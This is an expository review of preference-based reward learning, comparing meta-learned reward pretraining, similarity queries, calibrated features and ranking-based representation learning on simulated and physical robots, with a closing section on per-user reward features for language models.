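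To test this, the researchers included a baseline called Init, which starts from the pretrained weights and keeps training them as PEBBLE does. On Meta-World it generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. Init also uses a standard optimiser instead of the inner steps whose sizes MAML had learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resetting. On a simpler task, making a simulated cheetah run at a set speed, Init did almost as well as the full method. The test speed of 1.5 metres per second lay between training speeds of 1.25 and 1.75, so the starting point was probably already close to the answer.

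### Six new jobs with a twentieth of the answers

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six tasks outside the ten used in pretraining. A program again supplied the answers from the true reward. The table shows the number of answers for each task, how long a person would need to give them at ten seconds each, and the number PEBBLE received when run with its usual amount of feedback.

| New job | Answers | Time for a person | PEBBLE's answers |
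|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 each | 33 minutes each | 4,000 each |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 each | 1.4 hours each | 10,000 each |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 6.9 hours | 50,000 |

With these budgets, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks. It matched an agent trained directly on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the reduced number of answers, and with 20 times as many, it did at best about as well as the new method. Halving the number of answers given to the new method made little difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, so some of the budgets were larger than necessary.

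(The PEBBLE in these tests is not quite the original. Hejna and Sadigh left out its initial phase of exploration without a reward, which they found did little for manipulation, and changed a few settings in ways that improved it.)

The twentyfold saving excludes the pretraining labels. Pretraining used 1.5 million labels, 6,000 for each of 250 reward functions, and a program generated all of them from known rewards. On the six test jobs, the method saved about 15,500 answers per job compared with PEBBLE. If people had supplied the pretraining labels, the method would have needed nearly 100 new jobs to save as many answers as pretraining used. The method therefore suits a developer who has many simulated tasks with known rewards and wants to teach the robot one more whose reward nobody has written down. The experiments do not show that a group of users could pool a few hundred answers each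 and get the same benefit.

### Human answers

The researchers also had people answer the queries. One person, who knew both the method and the benchmarks, trained policies on four tasks, using 36 answers for moving a point to a goal, 48 for Reacher, a two-jointed arm, 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close. Door Close took about an hour, and the person trained four policies in parallel in that time, two with each method. With 64 answers, the pretrained method could learn Window Close, but PEBBLE could not learn it at all.

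Three more people familiar with robot learning then tried Reacher. The new method beat PEBBLE for all four users, but its performance fell when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Agreement is meaningful here only because the researchers had set the goal that users were communicating. The experiments don't test whether the method can learn what a particular person wants when nobody else knows it, as in the coffee household.

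Many of the queries were hard to answer because picking the pairs on which the networks disagree tends to produce segments that a person can't tell apart. For example, if two segments differ only by a slight turn of one joint, three networks fitted to a few answers might put the chance that the first is better at 5%, 50% and 95%. The selection rule would favor this pair, even though the user sees the same movement twice. The information gain rule in DemPref subtracts the user's own uncertainty, but it would not reliably avoid such pairs because it estimates that uncertainty from the reward model, and a network that outputs 95% predicts that the user is nearly sure.

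For the experiments with human users, Hejna and Sadigh let people skip queries, although skipped queries still counted toward the budget. In the two Meta-World tasks, they also chose the first half of the queries at random and had the robot practise twice as long between batches, to give more behaviour to choose from. Pretraining also helped, because its reward sends the arm toward objects early on. A user of the new method might compare a closed window with an open one, while a PEBBLE user compared two arm positions in mid-air. In the Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer of the new method's queries and answered more of them correctly. On Reacher, the two methods' queries were about equally hard.

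Later researchers have tried to select answerable queries directly. *SENIOR* (2025) picks pairs of segments with clearly different motion, and reports good results on six simulated and four real manipulation tasks. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns a representation in which segments that people can easily tell apart lie far from each other, then uses it to choose queries. *SPEAR* (2026) predicts whether a query can be answered and weights the information gain by that prediction. Its answers come from a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) instead of a person, so it learns to avoid questions that are ambiguous to that model.

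Door Close shows a drawback of the prior. The pretrained reward encouraged the arm to take hold of the handle before closing the door, but the benchmark only requires the door to be shut, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into the door. PEBBLE had no such prior and made real progress on this task. Hejna and Sadigh conclude that pretraining can over-constrain the reward, and they expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones. But whether the prior was wrong depends on what the user wants. Someone at home might well prefer a robot that uses the handle, which the benchmark doesn't reward.

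### The Franka arm

In the physical robot test, a Franka Panda arm had to move its hand to a point or push a block to a location. The system could learn the goal only from comparisons, using up to 200 answers for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. Pretraining covered 75 reaching goals and about 16 pushing goals, with simulated answers. The policies also trained in simulation, then ran on the real arm without further learning. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in metres.

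| Test | Hejna and Sadigh's method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 |

The pretrained method came closer to the goal in all four cases. But its average distance was always outside the researchers' limits for success, which were 0.025 metres for a reach and 0.05 for a push. Results on the first pushing goal also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.175. Some of the remaining error comes from the move from simulation to the real arm, which has little to do with reward learning. The second pushing goal was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras tracked the block better on that side of the table. The results are evidence that the advantage holds on a real robot, but they don't show that the robot could do the tasks reliably.

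### ANOLE: ten answers and no new training

Even with a good reward, the robot has to practise. On Window Close, it took about 125,000 simulation steps just to reach the last of the 200 answers. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, avoid this by training the policy in advance. Their method, ANOLE, learns one policy for all the training tasks and gives it a latent context variable z, as PEMIRL does. For a new user, ANOLE only has to find the right z, which it infers from comparisons instead of a demonstration. Unlike PEMIRL, it needs the true rewards of the training tasks.

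ANOLE also trains a network that predicts which of two trajectories is better for the task encoded by a given z. To adapt to a new task, it samples a large set of candidate values of z and asks the user to compare pairs of trajectories. After the last answer, the robot acts on the candidate whose predictions contradict the fewest answers.

If every answer were correct, the best strategy would be a binary search, which chooses each question so that about half the candidates survive. But a single wrong answer would then eliminate the right one. Ren and colleagues instead assume that at most K_E of the K answers are wrong, a setting that information theorists have studied as a guessing game with a player who sometimes lies. Suppose that k answers have come in and e(z) of them contradict candidate z. ANOLE gives the candidate the weight

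Σ_{ℓ=0}^{K_E − e(z)} C(K − k, ℓ),

where C(n, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from n. The weight counts the patterns of future errors that would still be compatible with z being right. The total over all candidates is called Berlekamp's volume. ANOLE picks the question for which the larger of the two possible volumes after the answer is as small as possible.

With ten questions and at most two errors, every candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After the first answer, a candidate that agrees with it has a weight of 46 and one that disagrees has 10. A second contradiction would leave the latter with a weight of 1, and a third would eliminate it. (The published formula counts contradictions only up to the previous answer. Both possible answers to a question would then give the same volume, and no question would look better than any other. The count has to include the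 latest answer.)

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated locomotion benchmarks, such as running in a new direction. It had ten queries per task, and each answer had a 20% chance of being wrong. ANOLE did better than the simple binary search, random questions and two versions of a method that infers z with a neural network. With error-free answers, the binary search did just as well, so ANOLE's advantage comes from tolerating errors.

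These errors were independent, so the number of wrong answers sometimes exceeded the limit of two. With ten answers and a 20% error rate, this happens in about 32% of runs, which may partly explain why noise still reduced ANOLE's performance. In a separate test on three of the tasks, a human participant gave the wrong answer only 6.2% of the time, but the researchers had simplified the trajectories to two dimensions and shown the direction of the goal, which made the choices easier than comparing two ways of carrying a mug.

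Ten answers are enough for ANOLE because it only chooses among behaviours the robot has already learned. It assumes the dynamics stay the same, and it can only produce behaviours that some value of z encodes. Hejna and Sadigh's method needs many more answers, but it can adjust every weight of the reward network and train a new policy for a task the robot has never done.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, improve how such a method uses each answer. They arrange the task vectors so that tasks lie close together when the best behaviour for one also does well on the other. Each question shows the behaviours for two candidate tasks, and the answer rules out the candidates that lie closer to the rejected task. They prove that the search converges to the right task if the answers are correct, the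 vectors are arranged exactly this way, and the policy is already optimal for every task. They report substantial improvements over earlier methods on locomotion tasks and Meta-World with up to ten queries.

### What later robot experiments found

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, studied the case where a robot can already do a task and a user wants it done in a particular style. In one test, the user wanted the robot to close a drawer from the right-hand side. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole reward network on 200 comparisons, it overfitted to them and lost much of the original task. The network gave high rewards only in a small region on the right. A robot trained on these rewards learned to avoid the left side, but it might push the table instead of the drawer.

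Their remedy, FLoRA, freezes the original network and learns a small correction. In a layer with weight matrix W, it replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices and B starts at zero. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but with the width of 16 that Marta and colleagues used, the correction has only 8,192. In a test on a four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side, FLoRA succeeded in 65% of 20 episodes and full fine-tuning in 10%. A third method, which augments the data, succeeded in 75%, but the robot nearly collided with something in 40% of episodes, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

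A smaller correction can also adapt too little. With 200 comparisons on the drawer task, FLoRA kept more of the original reward than full fine-tuning but satisfied the new style less well. With 400, it did better on both. Marta and colleagues describe their fine-tuning baseline as similar to Hejna and Sadigh's method, but the baseline's network had learned only one task beforehand, and not through MAML. The result shows that ordinary fine-tuning on few comparisons is risky, which is another reason to limit how far the weights can move, by resetting or freezing them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) similarly keeps a prior reward as a first guess and learns a correction to it from preferences.

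In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested Hejna and Sadigh's method more directly. They gave it 100 labels on each of the earlier tasks (usually three) and 100 human labels on the new one. It did poorly on every task. Wang and colleagues blame the shortage of pretraining data, which was even greater than they suggest. They put the original pretraining set at roughly ten thousand labels, but the 2022 appendix gives 1.5 million. The retest is therefore little evidence of how the method performs under its original conditions, but it shows that the method fails with the amount of data that a few people could realistically provide.

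PrefO2O collects no answers on the new task. It represents each pair of trajectories by the difference between them and finds pairs from earlier tasks that play a similar role. It combines the labels of those pairs to guess which new trajectory is better, and the robot learns from these guesses. On eight simulated tasks, this worked as well as or better than learning from correct labels for the new task. The method can work when people judge related tasks by the same standards, such as efficiency and a stable grip. But with no answers from the new user, two people who want the mug at different distances from the laptop would get the same reward.

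Pooling data from a few tasks may not be enough to predict preferences on a new one, even with thousands of labels. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on 6,000 comparisons from three Meta-World tasks, with a description of the task as an extra input. On a related fourth task, it predicted 54.7% of preferences correctly, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 66.3% when each training comparison came with a reason, such as a firm grasp, and the model had to base its prediction on features that matched the reason. This required no additional queries on the new task. A program supplied both the labels and the reasons, so it is unknown how well the method works with reasons people give.

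Another of their tests shows why pooling tasks does not always remove a spurious correlation. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red when the job was to pick it up and always blue when the job was to push it. A reward trained from images on the picking job alone got only 16.7% of comparisons right once the colours were swapped. Training on both jobs did not help, although colour no longer predicted size across the combined data. Because the model also received the job's description, it could learn "red when picking, blue when pushing" and ignore size. Accuracy rose to 53.3% with four jobs and to 96% with reasons. Giving the model a task description thus prevents contradictory tasks from averaging out, but it also lets the model keep a separate shortcut for each task.

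Other recent work replaces the set of earlier tasks with a much broader prior. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) started from a vision-language model and trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They built the comparisons automatically, by pairing a success with a failure, a recording of the right job with one of the wrong job, or a recording with a partly reversed copy of itself. The model scores progress on a written instruction, and robots that learned from it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots that learned from the best alternative. In *ICPL*, by Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), a language model writes candidate reward functions from a description of the task and the simulator's code, then revises them after a person judges videos of the results. A developer who only needs a robot to do a new job may no longer have to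 collect comparisons from similar jobs. But Robometer's automatic comparisons teach the model whether the robot followed the instruction, and an instruction to bring the coffee doesn't specify how close to the laptop the mug may pass.

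## Pooled preferences against questions that teach the representation directly

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 1.5 million labels that a program generated from known rewards. A group of users might answer only a few hundred questions in total, so it matters what they are asked. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) argue that demonstrations teach a robot how to do a task, not what matters for doing it. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues extend this argument to preference queries and propose asking people about the features rather than about what they want.

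Suppose someone compares two robot trajectories for carrying coffee and prefers the one that stayed farther from the laptop. That trajectory also kept to the right, took longer and bent the robot's elbow more, and a network can fit the answer using any of these differences. If several people's reward models share their first layers, those layers have to keep whatever information predicts these people's answers. They may encode the elbow's bend instead of the distance from the laptop if the two usually go together. If these people care little about spills, the shared layers may also lose information about the mug's tilt, which a new user might need.

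### Similarity queries and the triplet loss

SIRL adds similarity queries, in which a person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike. Bobu and colleagues reason that people will find two behaviours alike if they match on every feature that matters, and unlike if they differ on even one of those features. For example, a person can pair two trajectories that keep the mug low and away from the laptop, even if they take different routes across the table. Each query uses three trajectories because people are better at judging relative similarity than absolute similarity.

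Training turns the answers into distances. Let d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖² be the squared distance between the representations of two trajectories. Call the chosen pair P₁ and P₂ and the odd one out N. The loss for one answer is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0).

It reaches zero when N is farther from each member of the pair than they are from each other, by at least the margin α. The standard triplet loss has only one of these terms, because it treats one example as the anchor and measures both distances from it. A similarity query has no anchor, so each member of the pair serves as the anchor in one term.

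Suppose α = 1, P₁ and P₂ start 1.5 apart, and N is 1 from P₁ and 2 from P₂. The first term is 1.5 and the second is 0.5, so the loss is 2. Training pulls P₁ and P₂ together and pushes N away. If P₁ and P₂ end up 0.5 apart and N is 1.5 from P₁ and still 2 from P₂, the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect.

Similarity answers can give more direct evidence than preference answers that a feature is irrelevant. If a person judges two trajectories similar despite very different elbow positions, the loss pushes the network to ignore the elbow. However, neither kind of answer can separate features that always coincide.

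After this training, the system freezes φ and learns each user's reward on top of it from ordinary preference queries, with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### A thousand questions in two simulated environments

Bobu and colleagues compared similarity queries with pooled preferences in two environments. GridRobot is a 5 by 5 grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Each trajectory is described by 19 numbers, which give nine positions and a final angle. The simulated person cares about the distance to each of the three objects and the size of the angle. JacoRobot is the arm environment with 2,037 inputs. Its four features are height above the table, whether the hand is upright, horizontal distance from the laptop, and distance from a person, measured so that a position in front of the person counts as closer than one equally far to the side.

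The main baseline, MultiPref, is multi-task pretraining on preference answers from 10 or 50 simulated people, with a separate output for each person. Three others represent different ways of doing without a pool:

- SinglePref learns from one imaginary user who weighs all the features equally.
- VAE learns to compress trajectories and reconstruct them, with no human input.
- Random is an untrained network.

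SIRL, MultiPref and SinglePref each received the same number of training queries, between 100 and 1,000.

The researchers used two measures. For feature prediction error, they froze the representation, fitted a linear regression from it to the four true features, and took the mean squared error on unseen trajectories. This tests whether a linear map can recover what the person cares about. For test preference accuracy, they fitted each of 20 new reward functions on top of the representation, using 10 to 190 preference answers, and counted how many unseen comparisons the fitted function predicted correctly.

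With 1,000 training queries, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments. With 100 queries in JacoRobot, the more complex environment, it did no better than guessing, because its representation was still bad and the system had frozen it. A version that started from the VAE's weights did about as well as the VAE. By 500 queries, SIRL had begun to outperform the baselines, so the similarity questions need several hundred answers before they help in JacoRobot. In GridRobot, 100 answers gave about the same accuracy as 1,000.

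More surprisingly, Random often did better than pretraining on preferences. In the accuracy test, the researchers let every method except SIRL keep training its whole network on the new user's answers, because those methods did better that way. Random therefore amounts to learning the new reward from scratch, so pretraining on the pooled preferences caused negative transfer, as pretraining on all the tasks did in MandRIL's tests. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference networks had learned features that correlate with the training answers but don't cause them. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a representation that had lost some of the four features would produce the same scores.

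### More people or more answers from each

MultiPref divided a fixed total of answers among people, so adding people left fewer answers from each. With 1,000 answers, 10 people gave 100 each but 50 people gave only 20 each, and with 100 answers, 50 people gave two each. In GridRobot, training on 10 people gave a lower feature prediction error than training on one or 50, and the network trained on 50 did worse than Random. In JacoRobot too, adding people did not reliably improve accuracy.

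*One for All* (2022) gives a formula for a related trade-off. It assumes that K people share a metric (a rule for how far apart two items are) and that each prefers items near a personal ideal. If d numbers describe an item, learning the metric and all the ideals takes about d² + Kd comparisons, or d + d²/K per person, leaving out constants and logarithms. With d = 10, that is 110 answers from one person, 20 each from 10 people, or 12 each from 50. Each person answers fewer questions as the group grows, but the total rises from 110 to 200 to 600 because every new person adds d unknowns. If the total is fixed, adding people eventually leaves too few answers for each.

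The formula assumes that the items are already described by d useful numbers, and it measures only how well the system predicts the people who supplied the data. Variety in the pool also helps with unseen users. But the rewards in these environments are weighted sums of four features, so four people with different enough weights could in principle reveal all four features, if each gave enough answers. Ten people already provide more than that, and it is plausible that the other 40 mostly diluted the data.

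Similarity queries avoid the division, because every answer trains the same representation, whoever gives it. This holds exactly in the simulation, because the program that answered the queries always measured similarity as distance in the same four features. Real people may disagree about what is similar. For example, someone who doesn't care about laptops may call two trajectories similar when another person would call them different.

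### Ten people and a smaller effect

To test answers from real people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 10 participants, most with a technical background, and explained to them the only two features in a simplified version of JacoRobot, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, then received a scenario and answered 100 preference queries to match it. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen made it safer to stay high above the table.

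A representation trained on all 1,000 similarity answers predicted the two features about twice as well as a random one. Bobu and colleagues then fitted a reward to 70 of each person's preference answers and tested it on the other 30. The SIRL representation gave higher accuracy than Random (p = 0.02), even when it was trained only on the other nine people's similarity answers (p = 0.04), which is the study's closest test of an unseen user. Both differences are only narrowly significant, and the researchers describe the effect as much smaller than in simulation.

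They attribute part of the shortfall to the interface, which showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. Some participants judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle. Others found it hard to choose when one pair of trajectories matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. The answer then depends on which feature seems more important, so a similarity query may not be as independent of preferences as the method assumes.

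The study also left out MultiPref. Random was a reasonable baseline because it had been the strongest realistic one in simulation, but the result doesn't show that similarity answers from real people beat pooled preferences from real people. The researchers chose the features and scenarios, so the participants did not have to find out what they themselves cared about.

### Calibrated features: separating values from context

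Similarity queries teach the whole representation at once. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) instead start from known features and study how context changes each feature's importance. For example, a robot may pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. A multi-task method could treat these as two tasks with different rewards. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the person's values haven't changed. The person cares just as much about safety, but distance from the stove affects safety more when the stove is hot.

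Their method learns a calibrated feature for each known feature, and the reward is a weighted sum of these:

R(s) = Σ_i θ_i φ′_i(φ_i(s), s).

Here φ_i is the original feature, such as distance from the stove. The function φ′_i adjusts it according to the rest of the state s, and the weight θ_i expresses what the person values. For the researchers' simulated person, a stove distance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as 1, or fully safe, when the stove is off, 0.74 at half heat, and 0.24 at full heat. The weight on stove safety is the same in all three cases.

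To train φ′_i, a person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, given the context. For the laptop, they might choose an empty mug beside it over a full one. If the stove is off in both states, they can answer that the two are equal, which teaches the network that distance from the stove does not matter when the stove is off. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with φ′_i in place of the reward. Because each question concerns one feature, the person does not have to weigh the stove against the laptop, and it is clear which feature explains the answer.

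### Calibrated features against 10, 25 and 50 tasks

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared the method with JointPref, which they adapted from *Task-Induced Representation Learning* (2022). Like MultiPref, JointPref has shared layers and a separate output for each training task. They trained it on 10, 25 or 50 tasks and included a SinglePref baseline. In each of the three simulated environments, a robot arm carried an object near a stove. The object was a block of varying weight, a full or empty cup, or a sharp or dull utensil. The state had 23 numbers, and the reward had three features. Each method then had to learn 10 new reward functions from preference answers.

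In the first experiment, context affected only one feature, and each method had 100 pretraining queries. The new method spent all of them on that feature. JointPref had to spread them over its tasks, with 10 each for 10 tasks, four each for 25 and two each for 50. After five preference answers on a new reward, calibrated features led the best baseline by between 6 and 15 percentage points, depending on the feature. (The paper reports the largest gain as "up to 15%", but it is a difference in points, from 65.3% to 80.2% of comparisons right.)

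In the second experiment, context affected all three features, and each method had 300 pretraining queries. The table gives the percentage of unseen comparisons that each learned reward predicted correctly.

| Environment | Calibrated features, 5 answers | Best baseline, 5 answers | Calibrated features, 10 answers | Best baseline, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
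| Cup | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Utensil | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

The gap was mostly narrower here, and the best baseline depended on the number of pretraining queries, as the budget problem predicts. With 100 queries, the best baselines were usually JointPref with 10 tasks and SinglePref. With 300, JointPref with 25 tasks was among the best, along with the 10-task version, because each of its outputs now had 12 answers instead of four.

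Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth of the baselines' preference queries to reach the same accuracy. That comparison counts only the queries a new user answers, not the 100 or 300 pretraining queries that all the methods had. Another advantage, which the accuracy figures don't measure, is that a system can reuse the calibrated features in any reward that includes the same feature, whereas the researchers had to retrain JointPref for each set of context effects.

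The researchers then asked 12 people to teach the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. Each person answered 100 questions per feature, which the instructions estimated would take 8 to 10 minutes, and then rated versions of the learned feature without knowing which was which. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average rating was 12.3 for the original feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. People could evidently answer this kind of question, but the study measured only their satisfaction with individual features and did not test a complete reward or compare the method with pooled preferences.

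It also showed how much people differ. Six of the 12 gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay farther away, and the other six described five variations on it. One wanted a safety zone around the person that no utensil could enter, with a larger zone for sharper objects. For the stove, seven shared a general rule and five had their own, including one who made an exception for a spatula. A group's average would be a useful starting point for such people but would miss their individual variations.

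### How even were the comparisons?

Both sets of simulations somewhat favoured SIRL's similarity queries. The program that answered them made no mistakes, and it measured distance in the same four features that the feature prediction test looked for. The rewards were also linear in those features, so the similarity answers came close to describing the right representation directly. A similarity query also has three possible answers, so it can carry up to 1.6 bits of information, against 1 bit for a preference query, and it requires three trajectories. The comparison therefore equalised the number of questions but not quite the information or the effort.

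The calibrated-feature method was given more information than JointPref. The researchers supplied its base features and, in the first experiment, identified which one depended on context. After pretraining, it had only three weights to fit, and the simulated rewards were in fact weighted sums of three calibrated features. JointPref had to learn this structure from preference answers, and fitted a small network with 32 units on top of seven unnamed quantities. Its lower accuracy with five answers may be due as much to the missing structure as to the type of question. The simulated people also answered reliably, picking the right state 98% of the time when two states differed by 0.2 on a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

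The pretraining budgets matter most for the objection. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose 100 queries per feature because the calibrated features had roughly converged at that number, while JointPref needed more queries as the number of tasks grew. An output trained on only two answers has almost nothing to learn from. Hejna and Sadigh used 6,000 comparisons for each training reward, and their pretraining helped a great deal. The two results are compatible because Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested a budget that a few people could supply in an afternoon, while Hejna and Sadigh used one that a simulator can supply.

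Neither paper tested MAML or a latent context variable. *SIRL* cites Gleave and Habryka for MultiPref, which learns its features, but Gleave and Habryka's method keeps them fixed. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite Mandi and colleagues' results to justify comparing only with pretraining, but the agents in those results could see which task they faced. A starting point trained for quick adaptation might have done better than the shared layers, or the same shortage of data might have limited it.

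*Task-Induced Representation Learning* found task data more useful. In four visually complex environments full of distractors, representations learned from earlier tasks made new tasks faster to learn than those learned without task information. The rewards of earlier tasks can evidently teach a network what to ignore. *SIRL*'s results partly agree, because in JacoRobot the VAE, which had no human input, did much worse than the preference networks. Pooled preferences seem better than reconstructing the input, but with about 1,000 answers they can still be worse than learning from scratch.

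### Testing for spurious features directly

*SIRL* infers the presence of spurious features from bad scores, whereas Hwang and colleagues built them into their two-cube experiments by making colour predict size within each job. Pooling two jobs did not help with picking when the robot saw images, but it helped somewhat when the network received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers. After the researchers swapped the colours, a reward for picking got 54% of comparisons right when trained on that job alone, 60% with a second job and 71% with four.

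Adding more comparisons helped only modestly. With two tasks, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 increased accuracy on picking from 57% to 69%. Accuracy on placing a cube in a bin rose from 67% to 82% at 1,000 comparisons, then fell to 77% at 2,000. If the large cube is always red in the added comparisons too, training on them does not penalise the network for using colour.

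Another test used floor colour as a false cue. In a pushing job, good trajectories had a blue floor and bad ones a grey floor, and in a second job with a wall as an obstacle the colours were reversed. When the colours were swapped after training, rewards trained separately on the two jobs got 23% and 11% of comparisons right, far below guessing. Pooling raised this to only 37% and 23%. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism behind Bobu and colleagues' objection, although the researchers made the false cue perfectly reliable in training, which it would rarely be in a home. Tien and colleagues found that noisy answers and missing information about the state, both common with real users, also make a learned reward more likely to depend on the wrong feature.

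Hwang and colleagues' remedy, a reason with each preference, combines a question about the reward with one about the representation. A language model turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. The method then splits the representation of each trajectory in two:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Only φ∥, the part that points along the reason, is allowed to explain the person's choice. In the stricter version of the method, the reward computed from φ⊥ has to be about the same for both trajectories. If colour is in φ⊥, the reward can't distinguish the cubes by colour. With 200 comparisons per job, the stricter version reached 73% on picking after the colour swap, which was better than the result with 2,000 comparisons without reasons. In the background test, a less strict version reached 79% and 90%.

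People would not have to explain every answer. Accuracy on picking was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons and 82% when all of them did. The cube experiments had only one true reason, though, and a program supplied it. A person who says "that one looked safer" would give the method much less information.

*Masked IRL* (2025) gets similar information without asking anybody. It gives a language model the person's instruction and a description of the robot's state, and the model marks which parts of the state are relevant. A second term in the training loss then discourages the reward from changing when the other parts do. This saves effort, but the language model has to infer what matters to the user. If it misses an unusual concern, training would teach the reward to ignore that concern.

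Reward models for language models have the same problem. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that they can exploit spurious correlations in preference data, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the length and style of a reply as examples. To address this, the second paper divides the representation into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not affect it.

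### Preference rankings that teach a representation

Preferences can teach a good representation if the system uses them for nothing else. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, start from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method, RAPL, uses a person's answers only to train a new last layer, which has 32 outputs. The person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. RAPL takes this to mean that the best video, i, is closer to the middle one, j, than to the worst one, k, and fits the layer with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

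P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))).

The distance d is the smallest total difference between the frames of two videos over all ways of matching them, calculated by optimal transport. (The published formula for d has an extra minus sign, which would make badly matched videos count as close.) RAPL computes rewards by comparing the robot's video with one of preferred behaviour, without training a separate reward network. Each frame's reward is higher the less it differs from the frames it is matched to.

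In a simulated test, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, robots trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, they succeeded 45% of the time. Robots trained on the reward from a network that learned to predict it directly from the same 150 rankings succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. Attention maps showed that this network relied on the robot's arm and the background, the failure that Bobu and colleagues describe. With 300 rankings, its attention moved partly to the objects.

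The most relevant comparison uses RAPL's frame matching with the unchanged ImageNet network, which produced a reward with a rank correlation of −0.09 with the true one. Training on 150 preference rankings raised the correlation to 0.59, and from −0.02 to 0.61 in a scene with irrelevant objects on the table. Preferences therefore supplied most of the information the representation needed for this task, without any questions about similarity or individual features.

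RAPL computed its reward using 10 videos of expert behaviour that the direct method did not have, so the large difference in success rates is not due to the representation alone. Because its network was pretrained, RAPL also had to learn only which visual features to use, while SIRL, MultiPref and JointPref learned theirs from scratch.

The advantage also held on a physical robot arm, where a real person gave 20 rankings per task. The table shows how often the robot behaved as the person wanted in 15 test set-ups.

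| Task | Before training (%) | RAPL, 20 rankings (%) | Direct reward, 20 rankings (%) | Direct reward, 60 rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 20 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 20 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Pick up a bag of crisps by its edge | 40 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

With 15 trials per task, a gap of 10 points is only one or two trials, so RAPL with 20 rankings did about as well as the direct method with 60 rankings on the first two tasks, and better on the third. Needing fewer rankings matters in practice, since Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 for one task.

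These results suggest that preference answers are less of a problem than using a few of them to learn the features and trade-offs together from scratch. But RAPL learns from one person at a time, and the representation it learns may not suit another. Suppose its user is equally unhappy with an upright mug that passes close to the laptop and a tilted mug that stays far away. This user always ranks the two similarly, so RAPL can place them close together, whereas a similarity query would keep them apart. A second user who cares only about the laptop needs a representation that separates them. Tian and colleagues tested whether the representation transfers to a different robot arm, where the correlation with the true reward was 0.47, but not to a different person.

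## Shared reward features and user vectors in language models

RAPL could learn from 20 rankings because a pretrained network had already supplied the visual features. Pretrained language models can supply features for text in the same way. A developer can give the model a prompt and a response and take the output of its last internal layer, a list of several thousand numbers called an embedding. The reward then only has to be a small function of the embedding.

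In this setting, each user is a task, and the data are comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. The prompt rarely reveals what the user prefers. Two people can ask how vaccines work in the same words, but one may want three sentences and the other the immunology. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system with a single reward can at best give everyone the majority's response, which disappoints the other 49%.

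Researchers have tried two main ways of sharing structure between users. One gives all users the same few reward features and fits separate weights for each user. The other trains a network to map a user's past answers to a vector that describes the user.

### Two users, two features

Write φ(x, y) for the features of response y to prompt x, and w_u for the weights of user u. The reward is the weighted sum w_u · φ(x, y), so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

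P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · (φ(A) − φ(B))),

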